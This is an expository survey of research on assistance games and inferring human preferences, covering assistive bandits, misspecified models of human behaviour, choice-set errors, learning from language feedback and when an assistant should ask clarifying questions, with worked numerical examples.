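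Suppose she knows one restaurant, whose meals are always worth 5, and has never tried another, whose meals are worth 7 three times out of four and 3 otherwise. The new restaurant is better, because its meals are worth 6 on average. On the first day she suggests it, and the meal is worth 3. After that she always suggests the familiar restaurant, because her one meal from the new one was worth less. If the assistant breaks the tie on the second day in favour of her newer suggestion, it orders from the familiar restaurant from then on. She never gets another meal from the new restaurant that could correct her impression, and the pair loses an average of 1 point a day for ever. The first meal is worth 3 with probability 1/4, so expected regret per day never falls to zero.

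Random errors in a person's choices average out if the assistant watches for long enough, but a mistake she makes while still learning what she likes can persist, because it determines what she experiences next. For example, one bad meal elsewhere might lead her to suggest the familiar restaurant a hundred times. An assistant that copies her choices treats the hundredth suggestion as new evidence, even though all hundred are based on that one meal.

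Proposition 2 gives a remedy for anyone who most often suggests the option with the best average so far. The assistant has to overrule the person now and then so that she can find out what she likes. It tries every restaurant again at ever longer intervals, and otherwise orders from the one she has suggested most. Her averages therefore approach the true values, and her suggestions improve. The experiments take up a shrinking share of days, so the average loss per day from them goes to zero.

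Chan and colleagues found a similar pattern in an assistant they trained. In one variant, the assistant starts each round by either choosing an arm itself or letting the person choose. The trained assistant first tried the arms evenly to give her experience with them, then watched her choose, and finally kept pulling the arm it judged best. An assistant trained to help someone who already knew the rewards skipped the first phase.

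### Poor advice that carries full information

It seems natural that a person who learns well alone would also be the easiest to assist. Proposition 5 is a counterexample. It concerns rewards of only two kinds, good (1) and bad (0), and a person who follows a rule called *win-stay-lose-shift*. After a good meal she suggests the same restaurant again, and after a bad one she suggests another at random:

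$$h_t = \begin{cases} a_{t-1} & \text{if } r_{t-1} = 1 \\ \text{any other arm, at random} & \text{if } r_{t-1} = 0 \end{cases}$$

Here $h_t$ is her suggestion, $a_{t-1}$ is the assistant's last order and $r_{t-1}$ is the reward it gave her. On her own she would do badly with this rule, because she leaves even the best restaurant after every disappointing meal. If one restaurant pleased her 90% of the time and the other 50%, she would go to the worse restaurant one day in six, however long she followed the rule.

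An assistant that knows the rule can work out every reward from her next suggestion. This example has three restaurants, and only she sees the last column.

| Day | She suggests | The assistant infers | It orders from | Her meal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | – | A | good |
| 2 | A | A was good | B | bad |
| 3 | C | B was bad | A | bad |
| 4 | B | A was bad | C | good |
| 5 | C | C was good | | |

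By the fifth day, the assistant has the same record as the person: one good meal and one bad one from A, a bad one from B, and a good one from C. On day 4 she suggested B, where her only meal had been bad. This was poor advice, but it gave the assistant exactly the information it needed about A.

Since the assistant can reconstruct all the rewards, it can run any bandit algorithm on them, so the pair can match the lowest regret possible in an ordinary bandit. Chan and colleagues tested this on four arms over 50 rounds, with an assistant trained by reinforcement learning. With its help, the win-stay-lose-shift player had an average regret of 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best unassisted strategy they tried. They attribute the small gap to their approximate training method.

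An assistant can learn from a person who isn't trying to choose well. She could suggest restaurant A after any bad meal and B after any good one, and an assistant that knew this code would do equally well. Chan and colleagues proved that an assistant can reliably identify the best arm only if the person's suggestions contain enough information about which arm it is. In their simulations, strategies whose first five suggestions contained more of this information led to lower regret with assistance (correlation −0.82). Less random strategies also tended to be easier to assist.

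The perfect code depends on rewards being 0 or 1, because "stay" and "leave" can't distinguish a meal worth 6 from one worth 8. It also depends on the assistant being free to ignore the person's suggestions. In the variants where the person's choices take effect whenever the assistant sees them, every uninformed switch loses real reward, so win-stay-lose-shift is much less attractive.

### When the assistant assumes the wrong rule

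In the example above, the assistant read "B" on day 4 as a complaint about A. If the person had been recommending B, it would have misunderstood her. To see how much having the wrong model of a person matters, Chan and colleagues trained assistants for one kind of person and paired them with others. The table gives the change in total reward over 50 rounds compared with no assistance. The "mostly greedy" person picks the arm with the best average 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random. Upper credible limit is a model of how people play bandits, in which they favour arms they are still unsure about. The Gittins index is a near-optimal strategy.

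| Person's actual rule | Correct rule assumed | "Mostly greedy" assumed | "Win-stay-lose-shift" assumed | "Already knows the rewards" assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly greedy | 2.13 | 2.13 | −0.60 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 3.75 | 0.94 | 3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.66 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | 2.43 | 1.76 | −1.19 | 1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.09 | −0.28 | −1.50 |

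The win-stay-lose-shift player gets the large benefit only if the assistant knows her exact rule. The benefit falls by three quarters if the assistant assumes she is a mostly greedy learner, and becomes a loss if it assumes she already knows what she likes. That last assumption is the usual one in research on learning preferences, and it did harm in four of the five cases. However, an assistant built for mostly greedy learners gave some help to all four people who had room to improve. An assistant can therefore sometimes help without knowing a person's exact rule, but the table doesn't show how to tell in advance which wrong assumption is safe.

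Wrong assumptions also distort what the assistant believes. In another test, it watched five choices and then estimated the rewards. For three of the five rules, when it assumed that the person already knew the rewards, it became more confident in its estimates but rated the true rewards as less likely than it had before watching anyone.

An assistant that correctly understands a person's biases may still not help her much. Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, simulated a person who gives losses more weight than gains and misjudges probabilities in ways psychologists have described. The assistant knew the exact size of these biases. It could also see which kind of reward each choice produced, but not how much the person valued it. In a bandit where the riskier arm was better, assistance raised the average return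 from 81.98 to 84.12, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, while an unbiased algorithm earned 100.44. In a bandit where the safer arm was better, the person's caution already helped her, and assistance reduced her average return from 161.41 to 159.18.

*Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) shows that the way a person explores can reveal to a passive observer how much less rewarding the other options are. Someone who always eats at her favourite restaurant shows only that it is her favourite. If she returns several times to another before giving it up, the gap was probably small. The paper's lower bound implies that the error in estimating an option's value can shrink no faster than one over the square root of the number of times she tries it, so halving the error takes about four times as many visits. An efficient learner makes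 few visits to poor restaurants, so her choices reveal little about how poor they are.

Here too the observer needs to know how the person learns. Guo and colleagues give the example of someone who tries restaurants at random for a fixed period and then keeps to the one with the best average. Her choices show which restaurant that was, but not how much better it was than the others. Their methods work for two standard learning algorithms, and the observer has to know which one the learner uses. They also found that the error of a simpler estimate, based only on how often she visits each restaurant, does not disappear however long the observer watches.

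*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) relaxes this requirement. Its observer assumes only that the learner's rule is close to one in a broad family of rules. Under these rules, the probability that she picks an option depends on her current estimate of its value and how uncertain she is about it. The observer needs a good estimate of those probabilities, and works backwards from them to infer her value estimates.

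In one version of the rule, a learner who is equally uncertain about two restaurants and picks them 69% and 31% of the time must believe that their values differ by about 1 unit of her uncertainty. At 70% and 30%, the inferred gap barely changes, from 0.99 to 1.05. Near certainty, a tiny error in the probability produces a large error in the inferred gap, since 99% implies a gap of 4.7 and 99.9% a gap of 6.2. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only the rounds in which the learner is still exploring. They recover what she believes about the rewards, which may differ from the rewards themselves. Their tests used simulated learners. The observer no longer needs the exact rule but still needs a fairly detailed model of the person, including how noisy the rewards are and how uncertain she was at the start.

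Chan judges his own work on the assistive bandit harshly. He recalls that the project began with a more general model, which also covered small grid worlds. After a conference rejected the paper, the team narrowed it to bandits, partly because that made the theory much easier. He thinks this "cut away most of what made the original formalism interesting", and that no one in AI safety really built on the work. The field moved to training reward models on people's comparisons. That approach has no person acting alongside the AI and doesn't explicitly model people's uncertainty about what they want. Chan considers assistance games too hard to apply directly to large models and not very fruitful as theory.

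His criticism of the bandit setting is fair. Chan and colleagues had listed the lack of a changing environment and of real people as the main limitations. The warning in Proposition 4 still holds, because a richer environment gives a learner more ways to get stuck. Roboticists also pursued the idea beyond bandits. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023), a robot that took the person's learning into account when planning made more effort early on to correct her understanding of how it moved, and then needed to assist less than a robot that ignored her learning. Laidlaw and colleagues have since trained an assistant in a much larger assistance game, and theorists have returned to studying such games.

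### A new preference every round

The person in the assistive bandit has one set of tastes and discovers them slowly. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies someone who always knows what she wants but may want something different in each round. She observes her current preference and takes an action. The assistant sees the action, but not the preference, and responds. Both then receive the same reward, and the assistant learns its size, unlike the assistant in Chan's model, which never does. Her actions have no agreed meaning at the start, so the two have to develop one as they play.

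Suppose a person has six possible moods but only two signals, such as putting out a red cup or a blue one. The assistant serves one dish for each signal, so it can use only two dishes. Dish X suits moods 1, 2 and 3, dish Y suits 4, 5 and 6, and dish Z suits 2, 3, 4 and 5. If they start with the dish that suits the most moods, they pick Z, and adding either X or Y covers only five moods. The best choice is X and Y, which together suit all six.

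With three dishes anyone can check every combination. When there are many moods, signals and dishes, finding the best set is a well-known hard problem called maximum coverage. Computer scientists have proved that even guaranteeing more than a fraction $1 - 1/e$ of the best result, about 63%, is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for it would also solve a huge class of problems for which nobody knows one. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues therefore measure regret against 63% of the best total:

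$$R_T = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{e}\right) \times \text{(reward of the best fixed code over } T \text{ rounds)} - \text{(reward earned)}$$

A fixed code consists of one rule that turns a person's preferences into actions and another that turns those actions into the assistant's responses. The researchers gave efficient algorithms whose regret grows as $T^{3/4}$, leaving out logarithmic factors. This is slower than $T$, so the regret per round shrinks towards zero, and the pair eventually earns at least 63% of what the best code would have earned. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can give this kind of guarantee for a higher fraction in all such games unless RP and NP, two classes of problems that most theorists believe to be different, are the same. A pair may still do better than 63% in any particular game.

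The exponent 3/4 comes from how the person and the assistant divide the work. The person keeps a plan for both of them and revises it rarely, about $\sqrt{T}$ times in $T$ rounds. The assistant doesn't see the plan, so it learns by trial which response to each of her actions gives the highest reward, and has to adapt after each revision. When the best responses change $p$ times, standard algorithms can keep regret to about $\sqrt{Tp}$. With $p = \sqrt{T}$, this gives $\sqrt{T \times \sqrt{T}} = T^{3/4}$.

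The pair can do better if they agree before the game begins on a code for spelling out a new set of responses as a string of her actions. After each revision, she sends the new instructions in this code, so the assistant doesn't need to experiment. Regret falls to about $\sqrt{T}$, which is the best possible apart from logarithmic factors. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, that reduces regret from 1,000 to 100. Nobody yet knows whether a pair can reach the faster rate without such an agreement.

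These theorems make strong assumptions about how the person behaves. The slower rate holds for a wide choice of learning methods for the assistant, but it requires the person to recalculate a joint plan from her whole history of preferences and to change it only as often as the algorithm permits. For now, the theorems describe two cooperating programs, one of which has the role of the human.

The guarantees also require the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before play begins. The preferences can vary in any way from round to round, but they cannot depend on what the pair has done. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that without this condition, regret can grow in proportion to $T$, so the average regret per round may never approach zero.

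Their argument is easiest to follow with three preferences and two signals, in a game where the assistant earns 1 point for guessing the person's preference correctly. In hindsight, a code that leaves out the rarest preference would have been right in at least two thirds of the rounds. But each signal can lead the assistant to guess at most one preference more than half the time, so two signals leave at least one preference that the assistant guesses correctly at most half the time. An opponent who has watched the game can choose that preference in every round. The person and assistant then score at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 of a point per round less than the best code, however long they play. The argument still works when they are compared with only 63% of the best code's score, if there are at least five preferences and one fewer signal than preferences.

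The proof rules out a guarantee that would hold for every way preferences might respond to past play. Any guarantee for cases where the assistant influences preferences therefore has to assume something about how they change. The proof doesn't show that an assistant must fail whenever it influences what people want, since few users choose their wishes in order to defeat their assistant.

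## The assumed speaker: rational, with known options and shared words

An agent that learns from what people say or do has to assume something about how they decide what to say or do. The usual assumption is the Boltzmann-rational rule. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, write it in a form that also shows the options. When each option has a known result, it becomes

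$$P(c \mid \theta, C) = \frac{e^{\beta r_\theta(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r_\theta(c')}}$$

Here $C$ is the set of options the person chooses from, $c$ is the one she picks, $\theta$ holds her values, $r_\theta(c)$ is the reward those values give to $c$, and $\beta$, as before, sets how reliable her choices are. The agent infers which values would make $c$ a likely choice. It can infer the wrong values if it has the wrong $\beta$, if her mistakes follow a pattern, if she chose $c$ to communicate something, or if she never considered some of the options in $C$. When she speaks instead of acting, the agent also has to know what her words refer to.

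### Noise and bias

Suppose a person orders Thai food on 73% of evenings and pizza on the rest. Under the rule, $\beta$ times the difference in reward must equal 1. An agent that assumes $\beta = 1$ concludes that Thai food is worth 1 point more to her than pizza, and one that assumes $\beta = 0.1$ concludes 10 points more. If the Thai restaurant then adds a delivery charge that lowers the value of Thai food to her by 3 points, the first agent orders pizza and the second orders Thai, although both have seen the same choices.

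The assumed noise also determines how much an agent learns from a single choice. If Thai food is equally likely to be 2 points better or 2 points worse than pizza, one Thai order raises the probability that Thai food is better to 88% with $\beta = 1$, but only to 55% with $\beta = 0.1$.

In both examples, a wrong $\beta$ changes the strength of the inferred preference but not its direction. People also make systematic mistakes, such as overvaluing rewards that come soon and overestimating their control over chance events, and these can do more damage. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how closely an agent's model must match a person's behaviour for the agent to infer her reward function correctly. The agent picks the reward parameters that make her actions most probable under its model of her. The paper measures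 the error in that model by KL divergence, which also appears in the RLHF penalty.

Their first theorem covers any decision problem with a continuous range of actions, any assumed model of human behaviour and any set of observed actions. It shows that, however small the allowed model error, some pattern of human behaviour within that limit makes the squared error in the inferred reward parameters more than half the largest possible.

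Their example is a bandit with a continuous range of arms, like settings on a dial from 0 to 1. The agent sees a person choose 0.9 and infers that she likes high settings. But suppose people who like low settings are a billion times more likely than the agent's model predicts to choose a setting in a band around 0.9 that is a trillionth of the dial wide. This affects fewer than one in a thousand of their choices, so the model is almost right. But a choice of 0.9 is far more probable from someone who likes low settings than from someone who likes high ones, so an agent with the correct model would infer that she likes low settings.

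Nobody behaves like this, and Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial. Their second theorem excludes it by requiring the probability of each action to respond smoothly to the reward parameters, a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if making chocolate more rewarding has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, making it more rewarding still cannot bring vanilla back. Then

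$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

where $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred reward, $\theta^*$ the true one, $\pi^*$ the person's behaviour, $\tilde\pi$ the agent's model of it, and $c$ a constant that is larger when the probabilities curve more sharply. Halving the average model error halves the limit on the expected squared reward error. The theorem also assumes that the correct model would pick out a single reward function. The smoothness condition can fail even in ordinary problems, and the paper gives a simple navigation task as an example.

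The researchers then tested a moon-landing game with ten human players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate these players and shifted the agent's model step by step from near-perfect play towards the imitation. The error in the inferred reward fell as the model improved, and simulated biases gave similar results. This is encouraging, though the reward in the game had only one unknown, the position of the landing pad. The researchers could also blend the players' recorded behaviour into the model, whereas someone modelling a new user doesn't know which changes would bring the model closer to her.

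Irrational behaviour can even help an agent that understands it. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated eight departures from perfect rationality, including random noise, short-sightedness and optimism. With seven of them, an agent that knew the bias learned more about the reward, at some strength of the bias, than it could from a perfectly rational person. A perfectly rational person orders Thai food every time, whether it is 1 point better than pizza or 3. A Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta = 1$ orders it 73% of the time if it is 1 point better and 95% of the time if it is 3 points better, so over many evenings an agent can estimate the difference from how often she orders pizza.

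In their driving simulation, drivers who planned seven linked steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their preferences. Among drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who cared most about speed overtook by going off the road. The agent was choosing among four possible reward functions. Watching the three-step planners left it about as uncertain as if it had two equally likely options, while watching the seven-step planners taught it almost nothing.

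The advantage disappears if the agent has the wrong model of the person. When Chan and colleagues had the agent treat biased people as merely noisy, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. It often did much better when its model had the right kind of bias but the wrong strength. This fits the second theorem of Hong and colleagues, which guarantees a small error in the inferred reward only when the error in the model is small.

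All of these people were simulated because of a problem that affects the whole field. To check a model of a real person's biases, researchers need to know what she values, but they can learn this only from what she says or does, and her biases may affect both.

### Is the person teaching?

A person who knows an agent is watching may act to inform it, as the paperclip maker did when she made one of each item. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens when the agent is wrong about whether a person is doing this. In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement but not whether it may also walk on the grass. When grass is allowed, a person who is just going somewhere takes each route equally often, while a person teaching the robot always takes the grass to show that it is allowed.

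Suppose the robot initially considers grass equally likely to be forbidden or allowed, then sees someone on the pavement. The probability that grass is forbidden rises to 2/3 if the robot assumes she is just going somewhere, and to 1 if it assumes she is teaching. The robot will therefore be too cautious in its conclusions if it mistakes a teacher for an ordinary pedestrian, and too confident if it makes the opposite mistake.

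Milli and Dragan proved a general ranking for games in which the person and the robot share a payoff $U$. Let $H_0$ be a person who acts only for her own reward and $R_0$ the robot that responds best to her. Let $H_1$ be a person who adapts her behaviour to teach $R_0$, and $R_1$ the robot that responds best to this teacher. Then

$$U(H_0,R_1) \le U(H_0,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_1)$$

The first and last inequalities hold because each robot is the best partner for the person it expects. The middle one holds because a teacher, by definition, does at least as well with $R_0$ as someone who isn't teaching. So the worst combination is a robot that expects a teacher and a person who isn't teaching. $R_1$ could still do better on average than $R_0$ if nearly everyone taught as the model predicts, so the ranking alone doesn't determine which robot to build.

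The researchers therefore turned to data from 60 people who had walked through grids of coloured tiles, some of them dangerous. One condition paid participants only for their own points. In the other, they also earned the points of a learner who would see their route, and they were more likely to visit several safe colours or loop over safe tiles. The robot that assumed nobody was teaching inferred the rewards best from the participants who were teaching. The robot that expected teaching did slightly worse with them, though not significantly, and worst of all with people who weren't teaching.

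Part of the explanation is that people differ. The teaching model fit better than the ordinary one for only 70% of the people who were trying to teach. In simulations with this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90%, but it still beat the other robot, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody identified. A model that mixed both kinds of behaviour predicted people's routes much better, but giving it to the robot did not improve the robot's inferences.

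A more accurate model of human behaviour can make inferences worse while another assumption is still wrong. Milli and Dragan prove this with nine abstract data points, which can be pictured as dinner guests. Three are vegetarian: two take lentils and one takes salad. Of the other six, four take steak and two take salad. One model of the guests matches these proportions exactly. A worse one has the meat-eaters choosing salad twice as often as steak. The host wrongly believes that half the guests are vegetarian. When someone takes salad, a host using the accurate model still puts the probability that the guest is vegetarian at 50%. With the worse model, the host lowers it to 33%, which is the true proportion among the salad eaters, because the model's error about meat-eaters cancels the host's error about how many guests are vegetarian. The theorem of Hong and colleagues doesn't rule this out,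 because it limits how large the inference error can be without requiring every improvement in the model to reduce it.

Assuming that a person is literal gives a better worst case, but it gives up the benefits of pragmatic interpretation. In the mushroom experiment, the gain from reading instructions pragmatically was much larger than the loss from reading descriptions pragmatically. An agent can also hedge, as the listener that inferred the guide's horizon did, but Milli and Dragan's mixed model shows that hedging does not always help.

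### Options the person never considered

Freedman, Shah and Dragan introduce *choice-set misspecification*, in which the agent is wrong about the options a person was choosing from. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper pack nearby that has more peanuts but a dull wrapper.

Suppose the agent initially considers it equally likely that she is thrifty and values the cheap pack 2 points more, or that she likes flashy packaging and values the expensive one 2 points more. She buys the expensive pack. With $\beta = 1$, an agent that thinks she saw both packs becomes 88% sure that she likes flashy packaging. An agent that knows she saw only the expensive one stays at 50%, because she would have bought it either way. If she buys the same pack five weeks in a row without ever noticing the other, the first agent becomes more than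 99.99% sure, even though her purchases are still no evidence of which pack she prefers.

Suppose the shop also sells a gift tin for $9, while the flashy pack costs $6 and the dull pack $3. The shopper is thrifty, sees only the tin and the flashy pack, and buys the flashy pack because it is cheaper. Suppose each step down in price is worth 2 points to a thrifty shopper, and each step up is worth 2 points to a showy one.

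| Options the agent thinks she saw | Probability that she is thrifty |
|---|---|
| $9 and $6 (correct) | 88% |
| $9, $6 and $3 | 50% |
| $6 and $3 | 12% |

In the last row the agent learns the opposite of the truth, because she took the best option she knew about, which is the worst one on the agent's list.

Freedman and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated grid worlds with patches of lava. In one case, a person had two bad routes available and took the one with slightly less lava. The agent's list of her options included shorter and safer routes but not the worse one she had rejected, so it concluded that she liked lava and long journeys. They compared each agent with one that knew the person's true options. When the agent's list only partly overlapped with the true options and the best option was only on the agent's list, regret averaged 2.06 and reached 24.7 in one case. When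 the agent's list also included everything the person had considered, regret averaged 0.23.

Median regret was zero for every kind of misspecification, because the agent often took the same route even when its belief changed. Freedman and colleagues also proved that average regret is zero if a person would choose the same thing from either of two lists, and each list is equally likely to be the one she chose from or the one the agent assumes she chose from. This is because any loss from mistaking the first list for the second is matched by an equal gain from the reverse mistake.

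They suggest that designers should err towards longer lists. The table supports this, since adding the gift tin takes the agent from 12% to 50%. But in the original peanut example, the longer list caused the error because it included a pack she hadn't seen. Their one test with a realistic bias also counts against the advice. A simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people might on hearing the word "goal". The agent's list also had a route that avoided the lava and stopped elsewhere, and this longer list led the agent to badly wrong conclusions. Longer lists seem to help mainly when they add options worse than the one the person took.

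Comparisons of two answers, as in RLHF, largely avoid this problem because the rater sees both. An agent that learns from purchases or demonstrations has to guess what other options the person considered.

### From menus to free language

The mushroom guides picked from 25 ready-made messages, but the teachers in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) could type whatever they liked. A learner steered a robot that collected coloured shapes, and a teacher, who could see what each shape was worth, commented after every round. The task was still a bandit, with 124 possible collections of objects on each level. In 1,040 messages from 104 pairs, praise or criticism of what the learner had just done appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptions in 34%, and instructions in only 6%. A menu of instructions and descriptions would have left out the most common kind of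 feedback. Teachers tended to begin with descriptions and move on to praise as the learner improved.

The researchers built an agent that turned each comment into a sentiment score and a list of features. It applied "Good job" to everything the robot had just collected, "top left would have been better" to the objects in that corner, and "I think Yellow is bad" to yellow. It then looked for feature values that would explain the scores. A pragmatic version added two conventions to this literal one: a bare "pink circles" counted as praise for pink circles, and unmentioned features lost value. With new human teachers, the literal version earned 34.7% of the highest possible score and the pragmatic version 42.8%. Human learners earned 44.3%, though they could also see their scores. The two conventions assume much less about the speaker than a full theory of how she teaches would. But the agent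 relied on hand-made word lists, which were feasible only because the game had a few colours, shapes and corners.

Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, studied what people reveal when they ask for a flight. If a user asks for "the JetBlue flight" and it happens to be expensive, her choice alone might suggest that she likes expensive flights. Her words suggest that the airline mattered more. Lin and colleagues assumed that people choose their words $u$ partly to get the right flight from the available set $M$ and partly to describe what they value:

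$$P(u \mid \theta, M) = \alpha\, P_{\text{action}}(u \mid \theta, M) + (1-\alpha)\, P_{\text{reward}}(u \mid \theta)$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the agent picked the user's best flight from new sets of three 59.1% of the time, compared with 52.8% when it used only the flight she meant and 57.8% when it used only what her words implied about her values. Words helped most at first. Later, users tended to repeat the same few concerns, while each new choice still gave evidence about every feature. The agent would have reached 62.9% if it had known which of the two sources to trust each time. Even a clear request such as "i like the cheap jetblue flight" is ambiguous, since the user may like JetBlue or may only be identifying one of the three flights.

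Like the mushroom experiment, both studies assigned participants their preferences. Lin and colleagues also tested their agent only on the 91 games in which the players had communicated best.

### What language models have changed

Language models have largely removed the need for hand-made word lists, and they can use context to fill in what a speaker leaves out. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, consider someone who guides a robot arm around a laptop and says only "Stay away". Their system shows a language model this path and the shortest one, and asks what instruction would explain the difference. The language model can complete the instruction as "Stay away from the laptop". It also marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene matter, and training discourages the reward model from depending on the others. The system did up to 15% better than earlier methods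 that used language, with up to 4.7 times less data. It still assumes the person chooses her path by the Boltzmann-rational rule.

A model that understands the words may still draw poor conclusions from choices. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model from 2024 that saw which flights a user had picked and recommended the next one. Before further training, it agreed with an ideal Bayesian assistant about as often as chance would predict. Training on the user's true choices raised agreement to 69%, and training on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations raised it to 84%. The second method taught the model to stay uncertain when it had little evidence. It also taught the model the Bayesian assistant's assumption that the user has fixed preferences and always picks her best flight,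 which is true in this task. If real users are less consistent, better training of this kind won't correct that assumption.

Letting a language model stand in for the person doesn't solve the problem either. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that the models it tested mostly chose in line with expected utility and did not reproduce human thinking. An agent that used such a model to predict a shopper's choices could overestimate her consistency, and would still have to find out which packs she had noticed.

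Results on longer exchanges are mixed. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) found that models could generally uncover preferences users had not stated, but their success varied considerably by task and topic. *CUPID* (2025) tested whether models could infer what a user wanted in a particular context from earlier conversations. Even when models received only the relevant conversations, less than 70% of what they inferred was correct. Some repeated what was obvious from the request, and some invented preferences. Newer models may well do better, but sounding plausible is still not evidence that a model's account of someone's tastes is true.

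People can check such an account if they can read it. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, start from the problem that two options usually differ in many ways. A student who chooses Brown University over Penn State probably likes small classes, but Brown also comes before Penn State in the alphabet, and nothing in a standard Bradley–Terry model rules out that explanation. Their method has a language model list reasons for choosing each option and condense them into a few named dimensions, such as privacy in moral dilemmas or emotional depth in films. After each choice, people see a plain-language description of what the system has inferred and can correct it.

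In experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films, learning along these dimensions predicted new choices better, and people's corrections improved the predictions further. Participants chose according to their own values, not assigned ones. The named dimensions capture only 14% to 17% of the variation among dilemmas, films and wines, and 6% among chatbot answers. Still, this approach lets people correct what the agent learns even when its model of them is wrong. The peanut buyer could delete "likes flashy packaging" from the list, even if neither she nor the agent knew that she had missed the cheaper pack.

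## From one message to a conversation

When the peanut buyer deletes a wrong entry from the agent's list, she sends a second message, which the mushroom guide could not do. In a conversation, the agent can also ask questions before it acts. The meaning of a message also depends on the messages before it. For example, "the other one" is a clear instruction to an assistant that has just offered two flights, but it is useless as a first message.

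A contextual bandit can't easily represent the value of asking a question. A question brings no immediate reward and helps only if the answer improves the agent's later actions, so an agent that counts only the current step's reward has no reason to ask.

### Judging a turn by the conversation it leads to

Single-turn RLHF has the same difficulty. A chatbot that lacks the information to answer well can answer anyway or ask the user for details. Lang and colleagues point out that a rater who sees only this turn can hardly tell which is better, because that depends on how the user replies and what the chatbot does with the reply. Other moves whose benefits come later raise the same problem. A seller's very high asking price may look like a blunder but be part of a strategy that ends in a better sale.

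Their remedy is to compare two finished conversations that began from the same context. They also drop the Bradley–Terry model, which would give every conversation a fixed score. Without such scores, a chatbot's way of conversing, or policy, can only be better or worse than another policy. Lang and colleagues therefore look for a policy $\pi^*$ that does at least as well as any rival $\pi'$:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

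The algorithm still has to give credit to individual turns. Leaving aside the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, it scores a turn by the chance that the conversation, continued from there, will beat a complete conversation by the rival. Suppose a direct answer leads to a win 40% of the time, and a question does so 70% of the time if the user replies helpfully and 30% if she doesn't. If three users in four reply helpfully, the question scores 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%, so training favours it over the direct answer.

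Lang and colleagues tried this in Education Dialogue, where a language model plays a teacher guiding a simulated student through a random topic. The preferences followed written principles about effective learning. Training on whole conversations did significantly better than training turn by turn, and learning directly from the preferences did better than a multi-turn version of RLHF that first fits a reward model. In another environment, where a car dealer tries to sell at the highest price, the preference method performed about as well as one that learned from the reward itself. These are early results with T5, a language model from 2020, but they show that comparisons of whole conversations contain enough information to train on.

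### Whether to ask or act

Training of this kind favours questions that turned out to help. An assistant can also work out beforehand whether a question is worth asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) extends the assistance game for this purpose. In its *conversational assistance game*, the state consists of the outside world and the conversation so far. As before, only the user knows $\theta$, which is now an intent in ordinary language such as "use non-dairy milk". The shared reward is the value of the final result to her minus penalties for the questions she reads, the answers she writes and the wrong actions she has to deal with. The assistant knows these penalties.

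The assistant keeps a belief $b$ over intents and updates it by Bayes' rule after each message $m_t$, given the earlier conversation $h_{t-1}$:

$$b_t(\theta) \propto b_{t-1}(\theta)\; \pi^{\text{user}}(m_t \mid h_{t-1}, \theta)$$

Here $\pi^{\text{user}}$ is the assistant's model of how a user with intent $\theta$ would talk. Nobody can list every intent a sentence might express, so in practice a language model proposes a few and scores how well each fits the conversation.

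The *value of information* of a question is the improvement in reward that the assistant can expect from having the answer. Let $R^{\text{act}}(b)$ be the expected reward of the best available action under belief $b$, minus the cost of that action, and let $b'$ be the belief after the user's next message. Then the value of acting now and the value of asking first are

$$V^{\text{act}}(b) = R^{\text{act}}(b) + \mathbb{E}\big[R^{\text{act}}(b') - C(\text{correction})\big]$$

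$$V^{\text{ask}}(b) = \mathbb{E}\big[V^{\text{act}}(b')\big] - C(\text{question}) - C(\text{answer})$$

The assistant asks a question when $V^{\text{ask}}$ is greater than $V^{\text{act}}$ and acts otherwise. If the action is final, the second term of $V^{\text{act}}$ disappears. If the user can correct the assistant, that term measures what the assistant gains by trying again, which is zero whenever she accepts the first attempt.

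Suppose a user writes "Book a table for Friday", and the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance she means this Friday and a 30% chance she means next Friday. The right booking is worth 10 points to her, and the wrong one is worth nothing. A question and its answer together subtract 1 point from that value.

If the booking is final, acting now is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. Asking first guarantees the right booking and is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the assistant should ask. If she can correct a wrong booking and lose only 2 points, acting is worth 7 + 0.3 × (10 − 2) = 9.4, and the assistant should book this Friday without asking. If she would lose 5 points, perhaps because the restaurant charges for cancellations, acting is worth only 8.5, and the assistant should ask.

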